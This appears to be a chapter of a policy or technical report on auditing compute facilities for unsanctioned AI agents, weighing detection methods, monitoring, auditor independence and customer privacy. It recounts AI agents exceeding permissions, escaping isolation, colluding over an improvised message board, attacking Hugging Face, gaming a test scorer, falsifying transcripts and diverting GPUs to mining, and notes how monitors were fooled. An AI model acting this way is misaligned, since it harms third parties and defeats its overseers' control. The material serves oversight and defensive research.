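Suppose the agent in the drug-research firm's account sends 5,000 requests to the firm's own language model, and the operator commits to a record of each one. An auditor who re-runs 0.1 per cent of the records has a 99.3 per cent chance of picking at least one of the agent's. The re-run matches the recorded answer bit for bit. The agent asked for summaries of papers, which is what the firm declared it uses the model for, so the auditor finds nothing false in the record and moves on.

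The operator can hash each job's signed delegation together with the job's other details, so that nobody can invent an approval after an audit begins. But an agent that has taken an employee's signing key can still attach a valid delegation to every job, so the auditor would have to ask the employee whether they approved the jobs.

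## Finding unsanctioned AI systems inside authorised accounts

The agent in the drug-research firm's account uses machines the firm rents, a key the firm issued and a model the firm runs. Its records are accurate, and its hardware readings look like ordinary inference. An auditor can find it only through its side effects, such as a new password or connection that nobody at the firm can explain.

### Six things to look for

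An auditor could search in the order below, which starts with records the operator and the customer already keep. The later steps need more access to the customer's systems.

| Step | What to look for | Where it shows | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jobs with no living owner | Scheduler log and staff list | The owner left and nobody took over |
| 2 | Spending nobody can explain | Bills and readings of chip use | A busy month |
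| 3 | New credentials | Login system | A new employee or program |
| 4 | Unexpected outbound traffic | Firewall, which controls network connections | A software update |
| 5 | Copied model files | Customer's storage | A researcher's backup |
| 6 | Agents communicating outside approved channels | Logs of agents and shared services | A tool that nobody documented |

The auditor makes the list for step 1 by tracing jobs to their owners, as described earlier. The list should also include timers and scripts that can start jobs later, since these could restart an agent after someone has stopped it.

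Spending is most useful for detecting unsanctioned agents in small accounts. If accelerators rent for $2 an hour, an agent running on one eight-accelerator server adds $11,520 to a customer's monthly bill. That would raise the bill by half for a firm that normally rents two servers. For a customer that rents 250, the rise would be 0.4 per cent, which the customer would probably attribute to normal variation.

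An agent that uses machines the customer has already reserved adds nothing to the bill. In the example facility's accounts, customers reserved 400,000 accelerator-hours that they did not use, enough to run 69 servers all month. The auditor therefore needs to compare the bill with how busy the chips were, and ask customers about reserved machines that were running jobs when the customer's staff thought they were idle.

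Even very small discrepancies can matter if the accounts are exact. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer managing computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, investigated a 75-cent error in the charges for computer time. Someone had added a user with no billing address, and he eventually traced it to a hacker in West Germany. Stoll could follow up 75 cents because the laboratory's accounts normally balanced. The example facility's accounts, by contrast, have a margin of error of 144,000 accelerator-hours.

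The new user at Berkeley would also have appeared in step 3. An agent that creates a credential may be able to return after its original job ends. The auditor therefore lists every key, account and administrator right added since the last audit and asks who requested each one. At the drug firm, this check would miss the shared key because it is 14 months old, but would find any new key the agent had made with it.

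For step 4, the operator can usually see which outside addresses an account contacts, even if encryption hides the contents. How useful this is depends on what the account is supposed to do. In a test environment with no permitted internet access, one successful connection is a finding. A research group may contact thousands of addresses a month, so the auditor would have to compare its current traffic with its past traffic.

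Step 5 is easier because model files are large: the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier takes up 16 gigabytes. If the customer agrees to a search, software can hash the customer's stored files and compare the results with the hashes of approved models and well-known public ones. This finds only exact copies, so the auditor should also ask about any other very large file that has no owner. The search can miss an agent that uses the customer's existing model or one hosted elsewhere, because that agent doesn't need to copy any files.

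Step 6 requires a list of the channels that agents are allowed to use to communicate. Without one, the auditor cannot tell an improvised channel from a poorly documented one. Logs of shared services can show where one agent leaves data that others read. Agents that work for the same customer may have good reasons to share data this way, but agents that a company meant to keep apart do not.

### A firewall alert at Alibaba

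Outbound traffic revealed the best-documented case of an AI agent misusing the machines it ran on. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. During these attempts, ROME could run programs inside an environment that was supposed to contain it.

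The team met urgently after Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The alerts covered attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder.

The violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with the machines' telemetry and the records of ROME's training. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that it had started the actions that led to the traffic. It had diverted GPUs to mining and, in one instance, opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone in past the firewall, although it had not been asked to do either in any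 of its tasks.

Most of the checks in earlier sections would have missed this, because the servers belonged to the team, the training job had an owner, and its GPUs were supposed to be busy. Mining on reserved machines might not have produced a separate bill. The firewall helped because it recorded the traffic independently of the agent. The team could explain the alerts only because it had also kept detailed logs of the agent's actions.

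The evidence comes entirely from the team that built ROME. Their account gives no dates for the mining, no amount of diverted GPU time and no estimate of how long the mining went on before the first alert. Axios reported in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* that neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment. The match in timing between the agent's actions and the traffic is convincing evidence that the agent caused the traffic, but outsiders have not been able to check the timing.

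### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face involved many more agents, and OpenAI had several chances to notice them beforehand. The company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and use security weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all had access to an internal store of software packages, which they used as a message board.

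The timeline below follows the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run posts the first message |
| 26 May | Agents use the package store to reach the internet; around this time an internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool reports scanning of the internal network; staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
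| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has taken administrator-level control of the package store, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI reports unusual activity involving identities and permissions |
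| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Staff therefore had some evidence of the problem 46, 14 and 6 days before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand how important the agents' communication was.

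Agents acting against OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert of 19 July, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack on its systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. The two companies then found that the same storage account appeared in both investigations.

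New credentials were among the clearest traces. During the clean-up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. Routinely comparing administrator accounts with staff requests should have flagged any that existed when the check was run, even if nobody understood what the agents were doing.

### What investigators could reconstruct

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

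More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message on 8 July. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the software that scored the test. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions to copy. A monitor that searched only for stolen answers might therefore have missed part of the agents' plan.

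One agent acted as a coordinator and gave hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received an assignment that led back to this coordinator. Each agent had a valid chain of authorisation back to the test, but by 11 July that chain no longer showed who had given many of the agents their current work. To find that out, an auditor would have needed records of the instructions agents gave one another.

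The agents also tried to falsify their records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained false records of commands or their results. The falsifications that METR noticed were small tests aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people, and the transcripts still showed the preparations for them. METR could not rule out more sophisticated falsification. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers or monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs or different attempts. Until someone explains the difference, an auditor should check an agent's own transcript against another record, as the ROME team did with its firewall.

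Even with this much access, the reconstruction has gaps. The investigators used AI models to read most of the material, using roughly $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. They warn that the models were often unreliable. A small fraction of the activity was missing from the data, and nobody could tell them why many agents stopped at once early on 12 July.

The period they examined also left out the first warnings. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the analysis to 7–13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later. METR had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's investigation or safeguards, so OpenAI is the only source for why staff did not act in May and June.

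According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of this kind of incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

### Monitoring inside AI companies

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident, and METR did not test it. An alert would also have needed a better response than the alerts in May and June received.

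The incident also exposed a gap in coverage. OpenAI had mostly used chain-of-thought monitoring on agents that wrote code for its staff, and less on research workloads such as these tests. It now aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools.

METR examined monitoring at four companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it studied their most capable internal models, with access to the raw chains of thought. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally, and METR combined their answers with its own tests and public evidence.

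METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. In one example reported in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026), an OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

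METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the companies' monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Current models have to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so METR thought they would find it very hard to evade the monitors as the researcher did.

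Neither the *Progress Report* nor METR's executive summary gives the share of agents' work that the companies monitored. An auditor would need that figure, because even a good monitor misses an agent it does not cover. The figure should be broken down by type of work, since an average could hide a gap like the one at OpenAI.

METR concluded that small rogue deployments were plausible, but not highly robust ones. This conclusion depends partly on the company starting an investigation. METR thought agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

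The events of July fit this conclusion quite well. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face within about a day of the alert on 19 July, after large numbers of them had used the message board for weeks. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of models most involved. They later found another version from the same family, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. The company was searching its own machines at high priority and still missed this small workload for six days, though nothing suggests that the workload was unsanctioned.

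METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but does not appear to have published a second one by early December. A copy of its *Featured Research* page lists only the original report, dated 19 May, and the Hugging Face investigation as recent work of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a newer METR report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but it estimates how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

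### Stolen accounts and hidden mining

Cloud companies have much more experience with human thieves, who also run unwanted work through valid accounts. Many of them mine cryptocurrency, because it turns stolen computing power directly into money. Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons* report of November 2021 looked at 50 recently compromised cloud machines and found that intruders had used 86 per cent of them for mining. In 58 per cent of cases, the mining software was on the machine within 22 seconds of the break-in.

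Cryptocurrency miners tend to be conspicuous. They earn more by working the machines harder, so they run the chips at full power and drive up the bill, and their machines contact known mining services. People who steal access to AI models can also run up large bills. In 2024 Sysdig, a cloud security company, described a theft of cloud credentials that could have cost the victim more than $46,000 a day in model use. An unsanctioned agent that makes a few hundred requests a day would cost far less, so a spending alert that catches most miners could easily miss it.

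Most figures on how long intruders remain undetected come from security firms. *M-Trends 2025*, from Google-owned Mandiant, reports a median of 11 days from break-in to discovery in the cases the firm investigated during 2024. The median was 10 days when the victim found the intruder and 26 when an outside party other than the attacker alerted the victim. These figures cover all kinds of intrusion, not just stolen cloud accounts, and exclude intruders who were never found.

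OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the attack began, which is close to Mandiant's median. The agents had first used the package store to reach the internet on 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI identified them. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, two days after they got in.

### Whether a periodic audit would have been in time

If a hidden activity begins at a random time and the auditor visits at regular intervals, the chance that a visit falls during the activity is:

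chance = days the activity lasts ÷ days between visits

An auditor visiting every 90 days would have had about a 3 per cent chance of being at OpenAI during the three-day attack, and a 67 per cent chance of visiting in the 60 days between the first message on 12 May and the start of the attack. With annual visits, the second figure would have been 16 per cent. An auditor can also examine old records, but finding the attack in them would have been too late to help Hugging Face.

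| Case | Signal that led to discovery | Time to discovery | Would a quarterly audit have caught it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Outbound traffic, matched with the agent's logs | Unknown | Probably not, because the traffic was intermittent |
| OpenAI's agents | Alert about identities and permissions, then matching credentials at Hugging Face | 9 days from the start of the attack | Possibly, if the auditor had visited before it and followed up earlier alerts |
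| Berkeley intruder | A 75-cent accounting error and a user with no billing address | Unknown | Perhaps, if the auditor had checked every user against the billing records |
| Intruders in Mandiant's cases | Various | Median of 11 days | Usually not |

The first two cases suggest that detection should rely mainly on continuous alerts. An auditor who visits every three months could not respond in time to mining software that arrives in 22 seconds, and an agent could do a lot of damage in three days. The firewall that caught ROME was already running when the agent made its connections.

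Periodic audits are still needed alongside continuous monitoring, because people may misread the alerts. The ROME team at first mistook its alerts for signs of an ordinary security problem. At OpenAI, staff correctly traced the scanning on 27 June to agents using an improvised message board, but they let the test continue without anyone asking why isolated agents were talking to each other.

A visiting auditor can read alerts that staff have already closed and check whether anyone established which workload caused each one, and whether that workload was supposed to be able to do what triggered the alert. If staff recorded only that the source was a known test, the auditor reopens the alert. Anyone who had done this at OpenAI in the last days of June would have found the message board about two weeks before the attack.

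The operator of a rented data centre would have less evidence, because it usually cannot read an agent's chain of thought or the messages between agents. It could send the drug firm a list of new keys, unfamiliar destinations and busy hours on reserved machines, and ask someone there to explain each item. If the agent has created no keys and contacts only the firm's own model during working hours, that list will be empty.

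## Protecting customers' secrets and keeping the auditor honest

If the drug-research firm's list of new keys and odd connections is empty, an auditor can look further only by reading the firm's prompts and files, which may describe a drug not yet patented. The firm has good reason to refuse, and some reason to worry about the records the auditor already holds.

### What each kind of evidence gives away

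| Evidence | What it can reveal about a customer | What the auditor uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Account records | Its owners, key staff and means of payment | Tracing a job to a responsible party |
| Job times and sizes | When projects start, grow and end, and when staff work | Compute accounting |
| Power readings | The type of work, and sometimes the kind of model | Checking idle machines and declarations |
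| Traffic | Whom it deals with, and sometimes the subject of an encrypted conversation | Finding unexpected connections |
| Prompts and outputs | Plans, research, and personal details of staff and users | Re-running requests and reading an agent's instructions |
| Model parameters | The model itself, which a thief could run | Re-running requests |

The first four rows contain none of the customer's own files, but they can still expose its plans. Suppose the drug firm normally rents two servers, but in March it rents 40 for three weeks, and traffic between its account and a children's cancer hospital rises tenfold. A rival who saw the log could guess which disease the firm was working on and roughly when it would have results. The log also shows that one username's jobs stop before sunset every Friday and start again on Saturday night, which suggests the employee's religion.

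Researchers have drawn this kind of inference from real records. For *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) collected phone records without call content from 823 volunteers. One volunteer had spoken to a cardiology group and called a hotline for a heart-monitoring device. The researchers inferred that this volunteer had an irregular heartbeat, and public information supported the inference.

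Encryption doesn't always hide the subject of a conversation either. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues used the sizes of encrypted messages to reconstruct 29 per cent of an AI assistant's answers and infer the topic of 55 per cent. Some AI companies have since disguised those sizes, but encrypted traffic recorded for an audit might reveal more as these methods improve.

The two-stage demand described earlier replaces names with codes, but this gives limited protection when there are only 400 customers, because a competitor might recognise the drug firm from the hospital it deals with. The first request should therefore also leave out usernames and network destinations, which compute accounting does not need.

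### When the operator has promised not to look

Operators sell confidential computing on the promise that they cannot see a customer's work, but an auditor wants to know what that work is. An operator that kept a way in for auditors would break that promise, and a thief might find the same way in. But without that access, an unsanctioned agent on a protected machine gets the same privacy as the customer.

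The operator can still count such a machine, name the account that rents it, measure its power from outside and see how much data it sends to which addresses. But the operator cannot search the customer's files or see which programs are running. If customers used 1,000 of the example facility's 10,000 accelerators this way, the auditor could trace the account behind every accelerator but examine the software on at most 9,000. The audit report should give both numbers.

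The customer could help by passing the machine's signed report to an auditor. The operator could make this a condition of the rental if it tells customers before they sign the contract. Some customers would still object to running any code they had not written. Their case would be stronger if the auditor wanted to browse their files rather than get the answer to one agreed question.

### Proving one fact without showing the data

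A program must be able to answer the question. For example, it can check whether every model on a server is on an approved list, or whether each job has a delegation signed with a current employee's key. A stray agent that uses the firm's approved model and a stolen key would still pass both tests.

Confidential computing offers one way to run such a test. As Baker and colleagues describe it, the customer and the auditor each encrypt their data so that only an agreed program on specific hardware can use it. Both parties can examine the program's code in advance. The hardware then runs the program and signs the result. The customer never sees the auditor's test questions, so it can't prepare for them, and the auditor never sees the customer's data.

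The customer might worry that the hidden questions are designed to extract its secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to "pass" or "fail" and preventing the tests from reading individual parameters. A pass-or-fail answer carries one bit of information, so an auditor would need 128 billion answers to copy a 16-gigabyte model. But one answer can reveal whether the drug firm's files mention a particular compound, so the program also has to restrict what the auditor may ask about.

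This method already works with large models. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that the protection slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7 per cent and barely slowed larger models. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has used such hardware in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues also expect that attackers could break current versions of the hardware.

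The sealed checking facility described earlier relies less on the chip's manufacturer. Re-running requests is practical for large models, but the complete facility is still a design.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) roughly estimates that the parts for a seal around an entire monitored cluster would cost less than 1 per cent of the cluster's price. That would be under $3.75 million if each of the example facility's servers cost $300,000. A checking facility would be much smaller. The estimate comes from a three-week survey of published research and leaves out the cost of the guards and inspectors that the design also needs.

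MIRI would allow data to leak at a few kilobits a second, which is too slow for stealing a large model. But at five kilobits a second, 54 megabytes could leave in a day, equivalent to several million words of text. That might include every document the drug firm cares about, so customers' secrets need a stricter limit than the one designed for models.

Zero-knowledge proofs would not need a sealed facility, but the computation they require depends heavily on whether the operator proves a whole answer in one pass or each token separately. The table applies zkLLM's proving time of 803 seconds per pass, for a 13-billion-parameter model, to the example facility and leaves out preparation.

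| Requests proved in a month | One pass for the whole answer | A separate pass for each of 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 accelerator working all month | 1,860 accelerators |
| 100,000 | 31 accelerators | 62,000 accelerators |

The figures in the first column are manageable, but the bottom right figure is more than six times the size of the facility. Even the less demanding version has been demonstrated only on a model much smaller than the leading ones. zkLLM hides a model's parameters but not its architecture (the plan of its layers and connections), which some AI companies also keep secret.

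For large models today, operators can use attested code for routine checks, but zero-knowledge proofs are practical for small samples at best. If the auditor suspects the operator itself, neither method is a good substitute for a sealed facility, which nobody has built yet.

### Spying and leaks

Customers also have to trust whoever runs the audit, and inspectors have abused such trust before. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The inspections had a legitimate purpose, but their equipment and staff were also well placed for spying.

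Baker and colleagues would have both sides vet the monitoring devices and strictly limit what the devices can do. MIRI suggests inspection teams drawn from several organisations, whose members watch one another. It also describes increasingly intrusive inspections, from looking at the outside of a machine to X-raying and dismantling it. Inspectors who take a server away have almost unlimited time to find hidden parts, but also to read any customer data left on its disks. The operator should therefore erase or remove the disks first, with the auditor watching, unless the auditor needs to examine them.

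Even an honest auditor can leak customers' secrets. An audit firm that inspects ten data centres might hold records on thousands of companies, which would make it a better target for a thief than any one operator. The AI industry already faces a similar problem. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own staff. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Anthropic usually withholds details of its models' architecture from the team, because evaluators may also work for other companies.

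### Auditors who need to be invited back

An auditor can keep every secret and still be too lenient with the company it examines. METR's pilot at four AI companies, described earlier, gives unusually frank evidence of the pressure to be lenient.

Any company could leave silently, so readers know that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed but can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. METR noted companies' redactions in the report only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

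METR also held back some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. That could be ordinary good editing. It is more worrying that METR says its working relationships with the companies influenced its judgement, including how hard it resisted redactions. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

But the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR describes this as an improvement on some earlier arrangements. They received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. METR has also criticised a company whose cooperation it depends on. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. An auditor that depends on a company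 for access can therefore still criticise it, though outsiders can't tell how much criticism that dependence prevents.

Two later agreements set clearer terms. The table compares them with the pilot.

| | METR's pilot, February–March 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company block publication? | No | No | No, but it can limit the evidence published |
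| What can it redact? | Any non-public information about itself | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some architecture | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Can the evaluator mention redactions? | Yes, and it did so where it thought them highly relevant | Yes, and it can call them excessive | Yes, and it can explain how they affect its conclusions |
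| Access to staff | Companies' staff answered questions | Anthropic encourages staff to treat the team as colleagues | OpenAI chooses which staff may talk, though Apollo can suggest names |

The Anthropic terms, which apply only to METR, come from Clubic and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator, the lowest of which needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

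Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its right to publicly explain the limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement. That right may matter a good deal, because UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons.

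Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. That criticism is fair on the published terms. An auditor looking for an agent that management doesn't know about may learn most from an engineer whom management would not think to suggest.

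Money can also compromise an auditor. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies supply the access and computing credits it uses. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two already run a joint business group. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they examine. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company.

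Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners answer to a regulator, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. For data centre audits, a regulator or an industry body could choose the auditor and collect the fee from all operators. It should also publish the list of facilities before the audits begin, so that no operator can withdraw unnoticed.

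### AI systems as reviewers

METR's six-person team can read very little of what a large AI company records. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that the team will spend most of its capacity just keeping up, and that some things will go unreviewed.

Reviewing individual requests would take even more work. If the example facility produced 100 million records a month and a person spent ten seconds on each, reading them all would be full-time work for more than 1,700 people. An auditor with permission to examine content will therefore want AI models to do most of the reading, as they did for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

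AI reviewers could also protect privacy. A model inside a sealed facility could read a customer's prompts, report a verdict and then be erased, whereas a human inspector would remember what they had read. Baker and colleagues consider both human and AI testers, and expect confidentiality to be more of a problem with humans.

This benefit depends on how often the reviewer is wrong. If it mistakenly flagged one record in a thousand, people would have to check 100,000 innocent records a month. At five minutes each, that would occupy more than 50 people full time, reading material that customers had expected no human to see. A reviewer that flags far fewer records may miss the agent.

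The auditor also has to consider whether the reviewer can be trusted. If the reviewer is a copy of the model behind the suspect agent, it may miss the same things the agent does, or even share its aims. The records might contain text that an agent wrote to influence whoever reads them. If the audited company supplies the reviewer, the company could affect what it notices.

Using models from two unrelated developers as reviewers would help, provided the models don't make the same mistakes. The auditor should also test each model with known examples of unsanctioned activity, as a company would test human reviewers, and publish the share it catches. People should read a random sample of what the models passed as well as what they flagged, because otherwise nobody would discover a model that had learned to pass every difficult case.

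### Lessons from weapons inspections

Arms-control inspectors have long had to look for violations at sites that hold legitimate secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows a state to request a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site in another member state. The host can then use *managed access* to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers, and limit inspectors to some of the buildings, which the inspectors choose. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty. If the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way.

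Nuclear inspections have similar rules. Many states have an additional agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency that permits managed access, partly to protect commercial secrets. From 1996 to 2002 the agency also worked with the United States and Russia on devices that could measure plutonium from weapons behind an *information barrier*. Inspectors would see only a green or red light and learn nothing about the weapon's design. A pass-or-fail test inside a sealed facility follows the same idea.

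These precedents offer limited reassurance. No state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access would work in a real dispute. The plutonium devices never went into routine use.

The comparison with chemical inspections also fails because a data centre keeps the evidence and the secrets on the same machines. Chemical inspectors can test a tank while the factory's computers are off, since the evidence they want is separate from most of the factory's secrets. A data centre host that covered the equipment and logged off the computers would hide what the auditor had come to see.

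AI models are also much easier to move than weapons material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as possibly enough for a bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month. A 16-gigabyte model could cross a 100-gigabit-per-second link in under two seconds. The treaties bind states that agreed to inspections, whereas the example facility's 400 customers may have agreed only to rent machines.

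Two parts of the arms-control model do carry over. The first is openness about hardware. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and Baker and colleagues consider the ownership of AI chips much less sensitive than what the chips are doing. The second is the separation of inspection from enforcement. The nuclear agency mainly reports apparent violations, and states decide how to act on them. An auditor who could also shut down machines would have more reason to look for trouble and would be more dangerous if corrupt.

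### Does the audit cost more liberty than it buys safety?

A government could use a system built to find rogue agents to watch people instead. Anyone who held every facility's job log would know what most of an economy was doing with AI. A government with those logs might look for newspapers analysing leaked documents, or companies working with an opposition party. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, warn that tools for monitoring AI hardware could help governments to surveil people who use it for legitimate purposes. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could also hinder innovation and concentrate power.

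The safeguards Baker and colleagues propose include requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action and focusing on very large workloads, which leaves ordinary users alone. A search for agents that can run on one server has to cover small customers too, so it can't rely on that focus to prevent overreach.

Critics can therefore argue that the audit would reduce liberty more than it would improve safety. All 400 customers would lose some privacy, even though there is most likely no unsanctioned agent among them. If there were one, it might pass every test or move to a facility that nobody audits. The records and the legal powers would remain, and a later government could use them for other purposes.

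Most of the useful checks need little new information. Operators already know who rents each machine, how long it runs and how much power it draws. They could look for jobs without owners, and for activity on idle machines, without sending a customer's name to anyone. Only an unexplained result would justify asking for more. Without narrow audits, governments may also turn to blunter measures. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States restricts exports of AI chips to whole countries, partly because nobody can verify how a particular buyer uses them, and that this affects harmless users too. After a serious incident, a government without a targeted way to check might order facilities to shut down.

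That reply justifies auditing ownership and machine time, provided the records are kept only briefly and used for nothing else, but it does not justify reading every customer's prompts. Reading them would certainly reduce privacy, and no published test shows that it would find stray agents in rented accounts at a tolerable rate of false alarms. The case for reading content is much stronger on an AI developer's own cluster, where agents do a large share of the work and the company can already read its own logs. Even there, the auditor should exclude conversations with the public unless a specific finding leads to them.

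## Deciding what a flag means and what to do

Hidden workloads are so much rarer than ordinary ones that even an accurate test will mostly flag legitimate jobs. An operator that stopped every flagged job would mainly interrupt customers who had done nothing wrong.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose the example facility runs 5,000 jobs that are not training and five hidden training runs. The auditor checks them all with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which in the laboratory recognised 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly gave that label to 3.06 per cent of other work. At those rates:

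- innocent jobs flagged = 5,000 × 0.0306 = 153
- hidden runs flagged = 5 × 0.989 = 4.9

About 3 per cent of the flags are right, compared with 97.4 per cent in the laboratory, where most of the work was training.

The real figure could be worse, because the error rates apply to 30-second windows and an hour-long job contains 120 of them. If errors in different windows were independent and one suspicious window were enough to flag a job, about 98 per cent of innocent hour-long jobs would be flagged. The auditor should therefore look at how much of a job resembles training. Some false alarms would remain, because a program that is misclassified in one window may be misclassified throughout its run.

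A second test helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the classifier. The table assumes that the auditor applies a second test, with the same error rates, to every job the classifier flagged.

| Tests | Innocent jobs still flagged | Hidden runs still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 153 | 4.9 | 3% |
| Second test, fully independent | 4.7 | 4.9 | 51% |
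| Second test repeats half of the false alarms | 77 | 4.9 | 6% |
| Second test repeats all of them | 153 | 4.9 | 3% |

Tests that rely on the same kind of evidence are likely to fail together. For example, legitimate inference on a large batch of documents could cause false alarms from both the classifier and a power meter. Calling the customer is a more independent check.

Running the same test again may add very little. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring for sabotage by its own models ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. If each trial had offered an independent 50 per cent chance of detection, only about one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten.

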